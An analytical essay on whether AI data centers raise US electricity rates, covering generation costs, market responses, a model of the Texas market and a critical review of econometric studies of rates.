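Way and colleagues fitted Wright's law to American nuclear plants and found an exponent of −0.20, which means that costs rose about 15% with each doubling of experience. They explain that the industry did learn, but much of what it learned was about risks it had underestimated, which led to stricter safety standards and higher interest rates. They still assumed constant costs in their forecasts, to be generous to nuclear power. Expert opinion did no better than a curve would have. A review that Farmer and Lafond cite found that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

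Lazard's nuclear range comes from the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Industry experts suggested to Lazard that the second was about 30% cheaper than the first. This is the best recent evidence that repetition lowers costs, but it comes from only one pair of reactors at one site. Small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in series, cost about $214 per MWh in Lazard's illustrative estimate, no less than Vogtle. Way and colleagues are skeptical of them because navies have built small standardized reactors for decades without any obvious fall in cost. Restarting closed plants is much cheaper, at about $71 per MWh, but Lazard's estimate covers only three of them.

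For gas turbines, the immediate problem is a shortage. Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years. According to SolarQuarter (2026), IRENA found that the shortage had nearly doubled the capital cost of new combined-cycle plants in the United States. Lazard has seen quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for plants due to open after 2028, which would put the cost of their power at about $107 per MWh. The levelized cost of gas power is already at a 15-year high, and Lazard's main estimate does not yet fully reflect those quotes.

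A surge in orders can raise the price even of a product whose cost falls with experience. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 turbines and can build 50 a year, and buyers suddenly want 100. If factories could double their output at once, cumulative production would grow by 10% that year, and a 20% learning rate would lower the cost by only 3%. In practice, new factories take years to build, so manufacturers raise prices and lengthen the queue until enough buyers give up or agree to wait. The price depends on this year's orders relative to this year's capacity. One busy year hardly lowers the cost of a mature product, because the experience curve depends on everything manufacturers have ever built.

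Shortages of key inputs also raised the price of solar in the mid-2000s and again in the early 2020s, and after the first shortage the price resumed its steep decline. Lazard expects turbine prices to ease at least partly too. But gas turbines have no comparable record of rapid price declines, and gas plants still need fuel.

Customers can keep paying for a shortage long after it ends. Suppose the construction cost of a gas plant doubles from $1,250 to $2,500 per kilowatt. If the owner pays 8.6% of that cost each year for 30 years and the plant runs at 60% of full output, the increase adds about 2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A regulated utility that buys when prices peak would normally pass this increase on to customers over the life of the plant.

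### From a cheaper panel to a cheaper bill

Most of the cost of a plant that uses no fuel comes at the start, so its owners' main expense is repaying lenders and investors. In Lazard's sample calculation, a 300 MW wind farm sells its power for $36.7 per MWh and takes in $53 million in its first year. Operation and maintenance cost $7.4 million, and nearly all the rest goes to financing and taxes. If the cost of capital rises from 5.4% to 7.7%, Lazard's midpoint estimate for the cost of solar power rises from $57 to $69 per MWh, which cancels almost all the savings from one doubling of experience. The estimate for nuclear rises proportionally more, from $153 to $215.

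Data centers also need power at night. In sunny regions, solar with enough batteries to run around the clock costs $54 to $82 per MWh, compared with more than $100 for new gas plants worldwide, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). IRENA projects that the cost of solar with batteries will fall about another 40% by 2035. However, Northern Virginia is not one of these sunny regions, and U.S. battery prices are rising.

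Lazard's estimate for PJM shows how much reliability adds to the cost of solar power. Solar has a levelized cost of $86 per MWh there, and each kilowatt of capacity produces about 1,577 kWh a year. PJM counts only 12% of a solar farm's capacity towards meeting peak demand, so other plants have to supply the remaining 88%. Lazard's figures imply that this backup costs about $66 per kilowatt a year, after subtracting what the backup plant would earn from selling energy. Each kilowatt of solar needs 0.88 kilowatts of backup, which costs about $58 a year. That adds $37 per MWh of solar output, for a total of $123 per MWh.

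If the price of panels halved, solar power would become cheaper by a smaller proportion. Way and colleagues assume that a whole system costs roughly 2.5 times as much as its panels. Panels are therefore about 40% of the system's cost, and halving their price would make the system about 20% cheaper. Around $9 of the $86 is maintenance, which wouldn't change, so the saving would be about $15. The backup would still cost $37, so the total would fall from $123 to $108, or 12%. If this solar power supplied a tenth of the region's electricity, the average cost of all power would fall by $1.50 per MWh, or 0.15 cents per kWh. That is 0.9% of the 17.30 cents that US households paid on average in 2025, or $1.50 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. The saving would arrive slowly, since it applies only to plants not yet built.

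This example leaves out the grid, because Lazard's levelized costs exclude network upgrades and congestion. Experience curves are little help in forecasting either. Way and colleagues had too little data to fit one for electricity networks, so they assumed that unit costs would stay constant. In their fast transition scenario, the world spends $670 billion on networks in 2050, compared with $530 billion if fossil fuels remain dominant. They expect savings from cheaper energy to more than cover the difference, but some of those savings are on fuel for cars and heating and would not lower electricity bills.

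The effect of growth on existing customers' prices depends on how the cost of new plants compares with that of the plants they already pay for. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that new plants tend to have lower average costs than the existing mix, so growth lowers prices, but they warn that supply constraints could reverse this. Generation accounts for roughly $76 per MWh of the average US retail price. Their argument was easy to accept in 2021, when new solar cost $36 per MWh. In 2026, new solar and wind cost only slightly less than $76 before any backup costs, and new gas plants cost well over $76.

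Power from a new gas plant costs 10.7 cents per kWh, less than the 2025 average retail price of 13.63 cents. A data center that paid 11 cents would cover the cost of its generation and still lower the average price, but it would contribute only 0.3 cents per kWh to the cost of the grid.

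## How a market is expected to respond to higher demand

The average US wholesale price in 2025 was $47 per MWh, but the cheapest new gas plant in Lazard's comparison needs $51 per MWh to cover its costs, so few investors would build one for energy sales alone. Economists expect growing demand to raise the price until new plants are profitable, and the added supply to then stop the rise. How high the price goes in the meantime, and where it settles, depends on how quickly customers and builders respond.

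### From higher demand to new plants

A hypothetical region has 40 GW of wind, solar and nuclear plants that cost almost nothing extra to run. It also has 30 GW of efficient gas plants that cost $30 per MWh to run, 10 GW of older ones at $60, and 5 GW of peaking plants at $150. When demand is 65 GW, an efficient gas plant sets the price at $30. If data centers add 8 GW, the grid operator also has to run some of the older gas plants, and the price doubles to $60. Generating the extra power costs only $330,000 an hour, but if the original customers buy at the wholesale price, they pay $1.95 million an hour more for the same amount of electricity.

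A price of $60 gives customers a reason to use less electricity and investors a reason to build plants. A new plant that can supply power for $45 is profitable, so investors keep adding plants until the older gas plants rarely run and the average price is back near $45. If the price falls below that, investors stop building, and growing demand and plant closures eventually push the price back up.

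Investors in Texas have responded to differences in power prices between hours. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), peak solar output there rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. The added solar made midday power cheap. Power at 1 p.m. went from being worth 93% as much as power in the most expensive hour in 2020 to only 39% as much by 2025. Battery owners can profit from that gap by storing power at midday and selling it in the evening. By October 2025, developers had increased the state's battery capacity from almost nothing to 8.6 GW.

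In the example, the price settles at $45, above the original $30. The argument implies only that prices return to the cost of a new plant, which may be higher than what customers paid before. Lazard's midpoint costs for new solar and gas plants are both well above the 2025 wholesale price. The wholesale price does not have to rise that far, because developers choose better-than-average sites where they can and gas plants in some regions also earn capacity payments. Still, the price could settle above its 2025 level even if the market adjusts exactly as the theory predicts.

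### Simon's bet with Ehrlich

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon made a stronger claim about resources in general. Scarcity raises prices, he argued, which leads people to find new supplies, use less and invent substitutes, and these responses eventually leave the resource cheaper than if the shortage had never happened. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 of each. The loser would pay the change in the basket's inflation-adjusted value over ten years. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

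Simon was lucky in the decade he bet on. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. But Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, measured prices by how long a typical worker has to work to buy the metals. By that measure Simon would have won in most decades, because wages generally grew faster than metal prices, even when those prices rose faster than inflation.

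The outcome of a bet on US electricity prices would have depended on the starting date too, because the real price rose until 1982 and then fell until 1999. Simon's argument also applies less well to electricity than to copper, because a country short of copper can import it from anywhere else, while electricity can travel only as far as the power lines allow. Even if the market response he described lowers prices over thirty years, households could still face high bills for ten of them.

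### How strongly customers and builders respond

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy or produce when the price changes by 1%. Watten and colleagues cite a short-run demand elasticity of about −0.1 for both households and businesses, so a 10% price increase cuts use by about 1%. They take this figure from Burke and Abayasekara (2018), who also found a long-run elasticity near −1.

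That long-run figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. It comes from comparing states with persistently high and low prices, so it counts factories that moved to low-price states, even though they still use power there. In *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020) instead followed Illinois towns that switched their residents to cheaper suppliers. The elasticity was −0.09 in the first six months and −0.27 after two years, and they projected that it would level off between −0.30 and −0.35. The response grows partly because people can turn down the air conditioning right away but replace the air conditioner only every decade or so.

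These elasticities apply to retail prices, and most customers are not charged the wholesale price. Works in Progress gives the example of a clothes dryer that uses 4 kWh. Supplying that electricity can cost from −$0.12 to $20 at wholesale, but a household on an average rate pays $0.64 every time. Wholesale power makes up about a third of the retail price, so even if utilities passed on every change, a 10% rise in the wholesale price would raise the retail price by about 3.4%. A demand elasticity of −0.1 at retail is therefore about −0.03 with respect to the wholesale price, and one of −0.3 is about −0.1.

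There are fewer estimates of supply elasticity. In the short run, it depends on how many plants are idle, so it is high on a mild spring night and close to zero when every plant is running. Johnson (2014), in *The price elasticity of supply of renewable electricity generation*, used differences in state renewable energy requirements to estimate a long-run elasticity of about 2.7. The estimate covers only renewables and predates the worst delays in connecting plants to the grid.

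For a small increase in demand, the two elasticities together give the change in price:

percentage rise in price ≈ percentage rise in demand / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)

Suppose data centers add 5% to demand in a tight system where the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the wholesale demand elasticity is −0.03. The wholesale price rises by 5 / (0.1 + 0.03), or about 38%. If the supply elasticity eventually reaches the roughly 2.7 that Johnson found, and the demand elasticity grows to −0.1, the rise shrinks to 5 / (2.7 + 0.1), or about 2%. Most of the price increase in this example therefore disappears over time, mainly because supply responds more strongly.

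### When higher demand lowers the retail price

Even when wholesale prices rise, the average retail price can fall, because more sales spread fixed costs more thinly. Watten and colleagues derive a condition for the net effect. Higher demand lowers the average retail price if

average price > running cost + (1 + *m*) × net capacity cost

The running cost is the cost of generating one more kilowatt-hour with existing plants. The net capacity cost is the cost per kilowatt-hour of building a new plant, minus what the system saves by running older plants less. The reserve margin *m* is the spare capacity the system must keep, often about 15% of peak demand. If the system already has enough plants, the capacity term is zero.

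Many power systems have had spare capacity. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* puts the average utilization of coal and combined-cycle gas plants at 50–55% over the past decade, and US surplus capacity at about 70 GW in the hours when supply is tightest. But a surplus in one region is of little use to a data center in another without enough transmission lines to carry the power.

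Even when new plants are needed, Watten and colleagues expect the condition to hold nearly everywhere. They estimate that a combined-cycle gas plant has a fixed cost of about 2 cents per kWh. Raising that by 60% for the turbine shortage and adding a 15% reserve margin brings it to about 3.7 cents. Adding the 2025 wholesale price as a rough estimate of running costs gives 8.4 cents, compared with an average retail price of 13.63 cents.

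That calculation includes no new lines or substations. Recent turbine quotes imply that power from a new gas plant costs 10.7 cents per kWh. At that cost, a data center that also needs 3 cents per kWh of grid investment would raise the average price slightly.

The table shows how the result can change for a system that sells 100 TWh at 15 cents per kWh.

| Case | Total cost, $ billion | Sales, TWh | Average price, cents per kWh |
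|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | 15.0 | 100 | 15.0 |
| 10 TWh more at 10 cents each | 16.0 | 110 | 14.5 |
| 10 TWh more at 20 cents each | 17.0 | 110 | 15.5 |
| 10 TWh more at 10 cents, and existing power costs 1 cent more | 17.0 | 110 | 15.5 |
| Utility builds for 10 TWh, but no new customers arrive | 15.6 | 100 | 15.6 |

In the fourth case, which can happen in a restructured market, new demand raises the price of all the power customers already buy. A wholesale increase of only half a cent per kWh, or $5 per MWh, would cancel the saving from the second case. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this effect for large increases in demand. Long-term contracts soften the effect by fixing the price of some existing power.

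In the last case, 6 of the 10 cents are fixed costs that the utility has to recover whether or not anyone uses the plant. With those numbers, other customers break even only if at least 55% of the expected demand arrives.

The condition also leaves out the price of fuel. If data centers make natural gas more expensive, electricity costs more even in states without data centers. Watten and colleagues estimate that generating power for data centers accounted for about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024, so they expect the effect was small until then.

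One group estimates that data centers slightly lowered household rates between 2015 and 2024. Crosier and colleagues reply that this was a period of modest growth and spare capacity, and they expect rising wholesale prices to affect rates more than shared fixed costs from now on. Both groups accept that supply constraints could raise prices, so they disagree mostly about whether builders can keep up with demand.

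### What slows new supply

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator simulates how the plant would change power flows at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to go ahead. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Since most operators study projects roughly in the order that developers apply, a useful project can wait years behind others that will never go ahead.

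Applying is cheap, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes at several sites for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies for the projects behind it, because those projects may have relied on upgrades that nobody will build now. One 242 MW wind farm was already running when a repeat study raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. The delays also raise prices. Works in Progress reports that PJM's 2025 capacity auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of its long-delayed renewable projects had been connected.

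Texas connects plants faster because it lets them start before grid upgrades are finished, as long as they agree to shut down when lines are overloaded. Other US grid operators offer a similar option, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed connection for 87% of the capacity they apply for, because only guaranteed connections qualify for capacity payments.

Price caps weaken the incentive to build plants that run only in emergencies. Suppose a peaking plant has fixed costs of $100,000 per MW a year and runs for 20 hours. To cover those costs, it needs to earn $5,000 per MWh above its fuel cost. If a cap limits that margin to $2,000, it recovers only 40% of them. Capacity auctions exist partly to make up the difference, but PJM caps prices in those auctions too.

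In states with cost-of-service regulation, a utility earns roughly the same allowed return on a plant whether power is scarce or plentiful. This steady return makes financing easier, but it puts the risk of a bad forecast on customers. It also rewards utilities for building more rather than using existing equipment better, a problem Averch and Johnson described in 1962. Households pay regulated charges even where generators compete. In one typical Texas utility's territory, these charges rose from 28% of the average household bill in 2002 to 40% in 2025.

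Investors also worry that the demand won't arrive. By October 2025, data centers seeking connections in Texas had requested 143.5 GW, compared with the whole grid's peak demand of 85.9 GW in August 2024. Investors don't expect all of these data centers to be built, but they don't know which ones will be.

Under such uncertainty, waiting can be worth more than building now, even when a plant looks profitable. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and is equally likely to be worth $150 million, if the data centers come, or $60 million, if they don't. Building now yields an expected profit of $5 million. Waiting a year and building only if the data centers come yields an expected profit of $25 million, or about $23 million after discounting at 10%. Dixit and Pindyck developed this argument in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It implies that investors facing uncertain demand wait for prices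 well above the level needed to cover a plant's cost, so prices can overshoot before falling.

### A model of the Texas market

Crosier and colleagues built a model of Texas to see how far prices might rise. It starts with a wholesale price of $30 per MWh, 8 GW of demand from data centers and 55 GW from everyone else. At a constant price, data center demand *X* would grow by 6 GW a year and other demand *I* by 3% a year. The price *P* is whatever makes total demand equal the available supply *S*:

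*I* × (70 − *P*) / 40 + *X* × ((150 − *P*) / 120)² = *S*

At $30 both fractions equal 1, and each group uses less as the price rises. Ordinary customers stop buying at $70, and data centers stop at $150.

If nobody builds anything, the price roughly doubles to $60 in ten years. To keep it at $30, supply has to grow as fast as demand would at that price. This means adding 6 GW plus 3% of 55 GW, or about 7.7 GW, in the first year and slightly more each year after. Solving the equation for 2031, six years after the start, gives these prices.

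| New supply each year, GW | Price in 2031, $ per MWh |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 6 | 35 |
| 9 | 27 |
| 12 | 20 |

Based on construction between 2015 and 2025, Crosier and colleagues estimate that Texas adds about 5.8 GW a year. They ran 1,000 simulations in which plants and data centers come online at random times and data centers vary in size. The 2031 price averaged about $33, with a standard deviation of about $6, so it fell below $30 in some runs. On these assumptions, Texas would need to build only about a third faster to keep its price from rising.

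The result is much worse when an investor chooses how much to build. The price reaches $46–49 after six years, barely below the $50 expected with no construction. This happens because the model has a single investor who owns every power plant in the state. At the start, this owner sells 63 GW at $30 and takes in $1.89 million an hour. By the model's demand equation, adding 1 GW lowers the price to $29.34, and revenue falls by about $12,000 an hour, even before counting the cost of the plant. The owner therefore gains by waiting until power is scarcer, and stops building again once new plants would reduce revenue from the old ones too much, even if data centers are still arriving.

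A newcomer with no existing plants would earn about $29,000 an hour from that gigawatt, while its competitors would bear the losses. Crosier and colleagues leave competition between generators to future work, so the $46–49 range better describes what could happen if a few large owners controlled supply and kept others out. Newcomers also have a reason to hold back from building, though a weaker one, because they know that rivals may build too and push the price below what they need.

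The model's six-year horizon also discourages building new plants. The model excludes income after 2031, so a plant finished in 2030 has one year to pay for itself, while real plants run for decades. The construction costs in this part of the model are illustrative, not estimates for real plants.

Other assumptions make the price increases look too small. In the ten-year case with no new supply, the price stays below $60 only because ordinary customers cut their use from 55 GW to about 23 GW. The model's demand elasticity is about −0.7 at the starting price, while the Illinois estimate after two years is equivalent to about −0.1 at the wholesale level. A wholesale price of $70 would add only 4 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and few households would disconnect because of that. If customers respond less than the model assumes, the price has to rise further to balance supply and demand.

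The model overstates supply by counting solar and wind farms at full capacity at all times and ignoring plant closures. But it also understates supply by assuming only 2 GW of new solar a year and no batteries, when peak solar output in Texas has recently grown by more than 5 GW a year. The model is most useful for showing how much depends on the pace of construction, and its dollar figures are much less reliable.

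### Whether AI companies can get enough power

Some analysts think that supply will respond because AI companies can afford to pay for it. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published a newsletter on this in December 2025, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky (2026) gives the main reasoning in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even from expensive sources. It can install its own gas turbines, as xAI did when it opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days. It can also use solar power or reduce its demand at peak times.

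It makes sense for the owners of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, to pay almost any realistic price for power if that lets them connect sooner. Works in Progress puts the cost of the campus, which will draw 1.2 GW, at well over $40 billion. Running at full power all year, it would use 10.5 TWh, which would cost about $500 million at the 2025 average wholesale price. If the owners write off $40 billion over five years, that is $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would add about 6% to that, while each month the finished site sat idle would waste about $670 million.

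*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes instead that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. But it too emphasizes how fast a data center can get power. Much of the disagreement is over whether companies can get power sooner by paying more. A company can if it installs its own turbines, but new turbines are scarce, so not every company can do this at once.

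Even if Epoch AI is right about AI companies, households could still pay more. When supply is short, the buyers who can pay most get the power and set the price for everyone else in the same market. In an extreme case modeled by Crosier and colleagues, with no new supply, data centers increase their use from 8 GW to about 40 GW in ten years, while everyone else's use falls by more than half. A company that buys its own turbines avoids bidding for power from the grid, but it still competes with utilities for turbines and gas.

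Ostrovsky makes the same distinction and thinks that household prices need not rise if developers pay for the infrastructure they need. If the cost does reach households, they can avoid little of it by using less electricity. With an elasticity of −0.1, a 20% higher price cuts a household's use by about 2% and raises its bill by about 18%. For a lower-income household that spends 5% of its income on electricity, the increase would take another 0.9% of its income.

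## Statistical studies of data centers and electricity rates

Customers' past rates should show whether builders kept up with data centers, but nobody can observe what Virginia's rates would have been without its data centers. Companies choose sites for cheap power, spare grid capacity, fiber-optic cables and tax breaks, so the places they pick were already different before the data centers arrived. Data centers can appear to hold rates down if developers look for places where power will stay cheap, or to push rates up if developers look for utilities that are already building fast. Several groups of researchers have tried to account for this with American data, and they disagree even about whether data centers raise or lower rates.

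### States where demand grew fastest

The simplest approach is to compare states. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) relates the change in average real price between 2019 and 2024 in each of the 48 contiguous states to the growth in its electricity sales. The analysis controls for seven other factors, such as rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements and dependence on gas. An extra 10% of growth in sales was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. The relationship was negative in all five of the overlapping five-year periods tested, but statistically significant in only three, and by a lenient standard (the 10% level).

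The size of the effect is believable. The average US price in 2024 was about 12.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. If 10% more sales cut it to 12.3 cents, each extra kilowatt-hour cost about 6.3 cents to supply. That is more than the wholesale price at the time but only half the retail price, as expected if utilities were mostly using plants and lines they already had. Power from a new gas plant costs 10.7 cents. At that cost, the same growth would lower the average price by only 0.2 cents, even if utilities spent nothing on the grid.

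Some of the correlation probably exists because higher prices reduce demand. In the Illinois towns that switched suppliers, a 10% price increase cut use by almost 3% within two years, so states with rising prices would have slower demand growth even if that growth had no effect on prices. Wiser and colleagues argue that demand responds too weakly for this to matter much over five years. Their results imply that states' demand growth typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points, so a 3-point response to prices could explain part of the pattern but probably not most of it.

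When Wiser and colleagues used only residential prices, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth in demand and seem to have received most of the savings because of how regulators divide costs. Nominal prices rose 27% for households and 19% for commercial and industrial customers between 2019 and 2024, according to *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), slides from Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle.

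In their slides, Berkeley and Brattle single out North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, which all added a lot of demand while their real prices fell. In these states, prices generally fell most at the utilities that grew most. Where most of the growth came from businesses, business prices fell and household customers were no worse off. But Berkeley and Brattle chose these states because growth had gone well there. They credit abundant, low-cost energy for much of the result, so a state that has to buy expensive power for its data centers can't expect the same.

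Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has since extended its data through 2025, and real prices still generally fell in states where demand grew faster. The consulting firm E3 notes in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that PJM is the main exception. These comparisons cover all kinds of demand, from factories to electric cars, so they can't isolate the effect of data centers.

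### The interstate highway plan

Watten and colleagues, who estimated that data centers slightly lowered household electricity rates, tried to isolate that effect with an instrumental variable, which is something that influences where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity rates. They used the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, and electricity rates in 2024 could not have influenced the 1947 plans.

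In its simplest form, the method divides one difference by another:

effect = difference in rates / difference in data center capacity

The estimate divides the difference in electricity rates between states with more and less planned highway by the difference in their data center capacity. Suppose that, among states with similar populations and economies, those with more planned highway have 50% more capacity and 1% lower rates. The method attributes the whole 1% to the extra capacity. If half of it comes from something else these states share, such as open land for wind farms, the estimate is twice as large as it should be. When the instrument is weak, the difference in capacity is small, and dividing by a small number magnifies any such error.

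The full version is a regression on 48 states over ten years:

ln(*R*) = *β* × sinh⁻¹(*D*) + controls

*R* is what utilities collect from households, and *D* is the data center capacity that companies have added in the state since 2015. The controls include household electricity sales, population, state GDP, year and region. Because the regression holds sales fixed, a change in revenue is a change in the average price. The inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹, behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined when *D* is zero.

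| Estimate | *β* | 95% interval | Strength of instrument (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 2015–2024 | −0.001 | about −0.005 to 0.003 | – |
| Instrument, 2015–2024 | −0.035 | −0.121 to −0.014 | 7.9 |
| Instrument, 2019–2024 | −0.017 | −0.034 to −0.006 | 21.6 |
| Instrument, year-to-year changes | 0.000 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 96.9 |

The main estimate is −0.035, meaning that more data centers are associated with lower household rates. The instrument is weak for the full period because its *F* statistic is below 10, the minimum economists usually want. Watten and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a method that remains valid when the instrument is weak, and the main interval lies entirely below zero. The estimate could still be biased if highways are linked to rates in some way other than through data centers.

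The paper also converts the coefficient into percentages incorrectly. Watten and colleagues write that doubling data center capacity lowers household rates by 3.5%, and their summary for EPRI, the utility-funded research institute where two of them work, gives roughly 4%. But 3.5% is the effect of a one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale, which is a 2.7-fold increase in capacity. A doubling is only 0.69 units, so the effect is −0.035 × 0.69, or about −2.4%.

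The paper also reports that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, when data center capacity in the household's state grew by "160%". That figure is actually an increase of 1.6 in the natural logarithm of capacity, which means capacity grew to about five times its 2019 level. Multiplying 1.6 by 0.035 gives about 6%, but 0.035 is the coefficient for the whole decade. The coefficient for 2019–2024 gives a reduction of 2.7%.

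The 6% figure is also implausibly large. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, a little over twice as much as five years earlier, so their growth added roughly 2.5% to national demand. If supplying that power had cost nothing, spreading the same costs over 2.5% more sales would have lowered the average price by about 2.4%. Households account for about half of electricity revenue, so even if they had received the entire benefit, their rates would have fallen by only about 5%. A fall of 2.7% is possible if the extra power cost about half the average price and households got nearly all of the savings. But such a large household share is hard to reconcile with the state comparisons, in which businesses gained most.

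Another weakness is how *D* treats states that started at zero. Because *D* is in kilowatts, a state's first 10 MW raises it by 9.9 units, while going from 2,000 MW to 4,000 MW raises it by only 0.7. Taken literally, the coefficient implies that the first 10 MW cuts household rates by 29%. *D* also leaves out capacity built before 2015, when Virginia already had many data centers. How much this distorts the estimate depends on how many states started near zero.

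The estimate from year-to-year changes is zero, with a narrow interval. Watten and colleagues conclude that the savings take years to appear, which is plausible because regulators change rates slowly, and would also explain why the six-year estimate is half the ten-year one. However, the main estimate would also be negative, and the estimate from yearly changes zero, if states with long highways have always had slightly lower rates than their neighbors. Because the highway plan never changes, the method can't control for each state's fixed characteristics, only for those of 16 regions. Controlling for new wind, solar, gas and storage capacity hardly changed the main estimate, which makes cheap wind a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out others.

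Watten and colleagues also looked for signs that households subsidize large customers. Within a state, 10% more sales to businesses was associated with about 1% less revenue from households, for the same household use. That is reassuring, but such correlations need caution because, in similar regressions on utilities' costs, 10% more business sales was associated with about 5% lower total costs. Serving more customers can't normally reduce a utility's total costs, and Watten and colleagues know of no theoretical reason why it would. One explanation they offer is that customers leave when costs rise.

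Despite these problems, the paper is useful evidence against a large increase in household rates from data centers before 2025, because none of its estimates for a state's own data centers is meaningfully above zero. The paper is much weaker evidence that data centers produced savings.

### Utilities that gained data centers

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices, investments and regulatory outcomes of the utilities that serve them. Average rates rose 2.7% and household rates 2.1%. The effect was concentrated at investor-owned utilities, where average rates rose 5.6%, and was larger in restructured markets.

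They attribute the rate increases to investment. After data centers arrived, utilities spent more on infrastructure, and regulators approved larger rate bases. Rates rose less where the new demand led to fuller use of the system, as the comparison of average and marginal cost would predict. The larger effect at investor-owned utilities also fits the incentive to overbuild that Averch and Johnson described, since only those utilities earn a return for shareholders.

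However, 5.6% is a lot for one data center to add. For an investor-owned utility that sells 20 TWh a year, a 25 MW data center running at full power would add about 1.1% to sales. For the average rate to rise 5.6%, total costs would have to rise by almost 7%, so each extra kilowatt-hour would have to cost about six times the average price. The estimate makes more sense if the first data center was usually followed by others, or if utilities built for much more demand than had arrived. Data centers may also have gone to places where utilities were already about to invest heavily.

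Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California also studied utilities and found a much smaller effect. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a National Center for Energy Analytics brief that Hiatt co-wrote, reports that doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with a 0.62% increase in household electricity prices between 2015 and 2025. That is about 0.1 cents per kWh, or less than $1 a month for a typical household.

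Ryu and Hiatt found the increase mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, with no statistically significant effect at investor-owned ones, almost the reverse of what Meeks and colleagues found. NCEA suggests that small utilities are less able to protect themselves against wholesale prices because they lack the scale and hedging contracts of larger companies. Both explanations are reasonable, and each may well apply to different utilities. But the two studies also measure different things. Meeks and colleagues report the 5.6% for all customers of investor-owned utilities, while Ryu and Hiatt looked at households. The arrival of data centers at a utility that had none is also a different change from a doubling.

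NCEA describes the retail figures as associations and warns that they may be too high, because a growing region can attract data centers and have rising rates for unrelated reasons, such as aging equipment. The same concern applies to any study of utilities that doesn't fully account for how developers choose sites.

### Counties that gained data centers

*The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, 2026) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that gained a data center with the change in similar counties that did not. For example, if rates rise from 12 to 13 cents in the first group and from 12 to 12.6 cents in the second, the estimated effect is 0.4 cents.

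The comparison fails if the data center also affects the second group. Counties often share a utility, which usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If 0.3 cents of the second group's increase came from the same data center, the true effect in this example would be 0.7 cents. Yue and Zeng therefore paid particular attention to counties where this spillover was small. Georgia Tech, where Yue teaches, puts the increase at about 5% in the counties where they could measure it cleanly. E3 reads the result as a small average increase in a subset of counties, and thinks it needs more work before anyone applies it to today's large clusters of data centers.

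Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, argue that companies choose where to open data centers, so counties that gained one were probably already on a different path. They therefore used two instrumental variables. One multiplies a county's closeness to long-distance fiber by the growth of data center revenue in China. The other multiplies the county's 1980 share of the country's urban college-educated population by revenue growth outside the United States and China. Foreign growth shouldn't reflect local conditions, because events in one American county don't affect demand for data centers in China.

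These instruments predict data center growth far better than the highway plan does, with *F* statistics of around 800 to 900. Between 1995 and 2020, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a county's cumulative data center revenue raised its electricity price by 0.009. This would be 0.9%, since Alvarez and colleagues describe their price changes as approximate percentages.

The units are probably wrong, though. The paper gives the average county's price change over those 25 years as 0.038, or 3.8% if it is a percentage. But the average US price rose by more than half, from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents per kWh. That is an increase of $0.037, so the paper's figures appear to be in dollars per kWh. The inverse hyperbolic sine is again the likely cause, because it barely changes numbers as small as 0.1.

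On this reading, the effects are implausibly large. The paper's estimate for having any data center is 0.039, which would mean that the price rose 3.9 cents more in counties with data centers than in those without. That is more than the total increase in the average county. Differences between states are a more likely explanation. California and the Northeast have plenty of fiber and college graduates, and their rates have risen for other reasons, such as wildfires.

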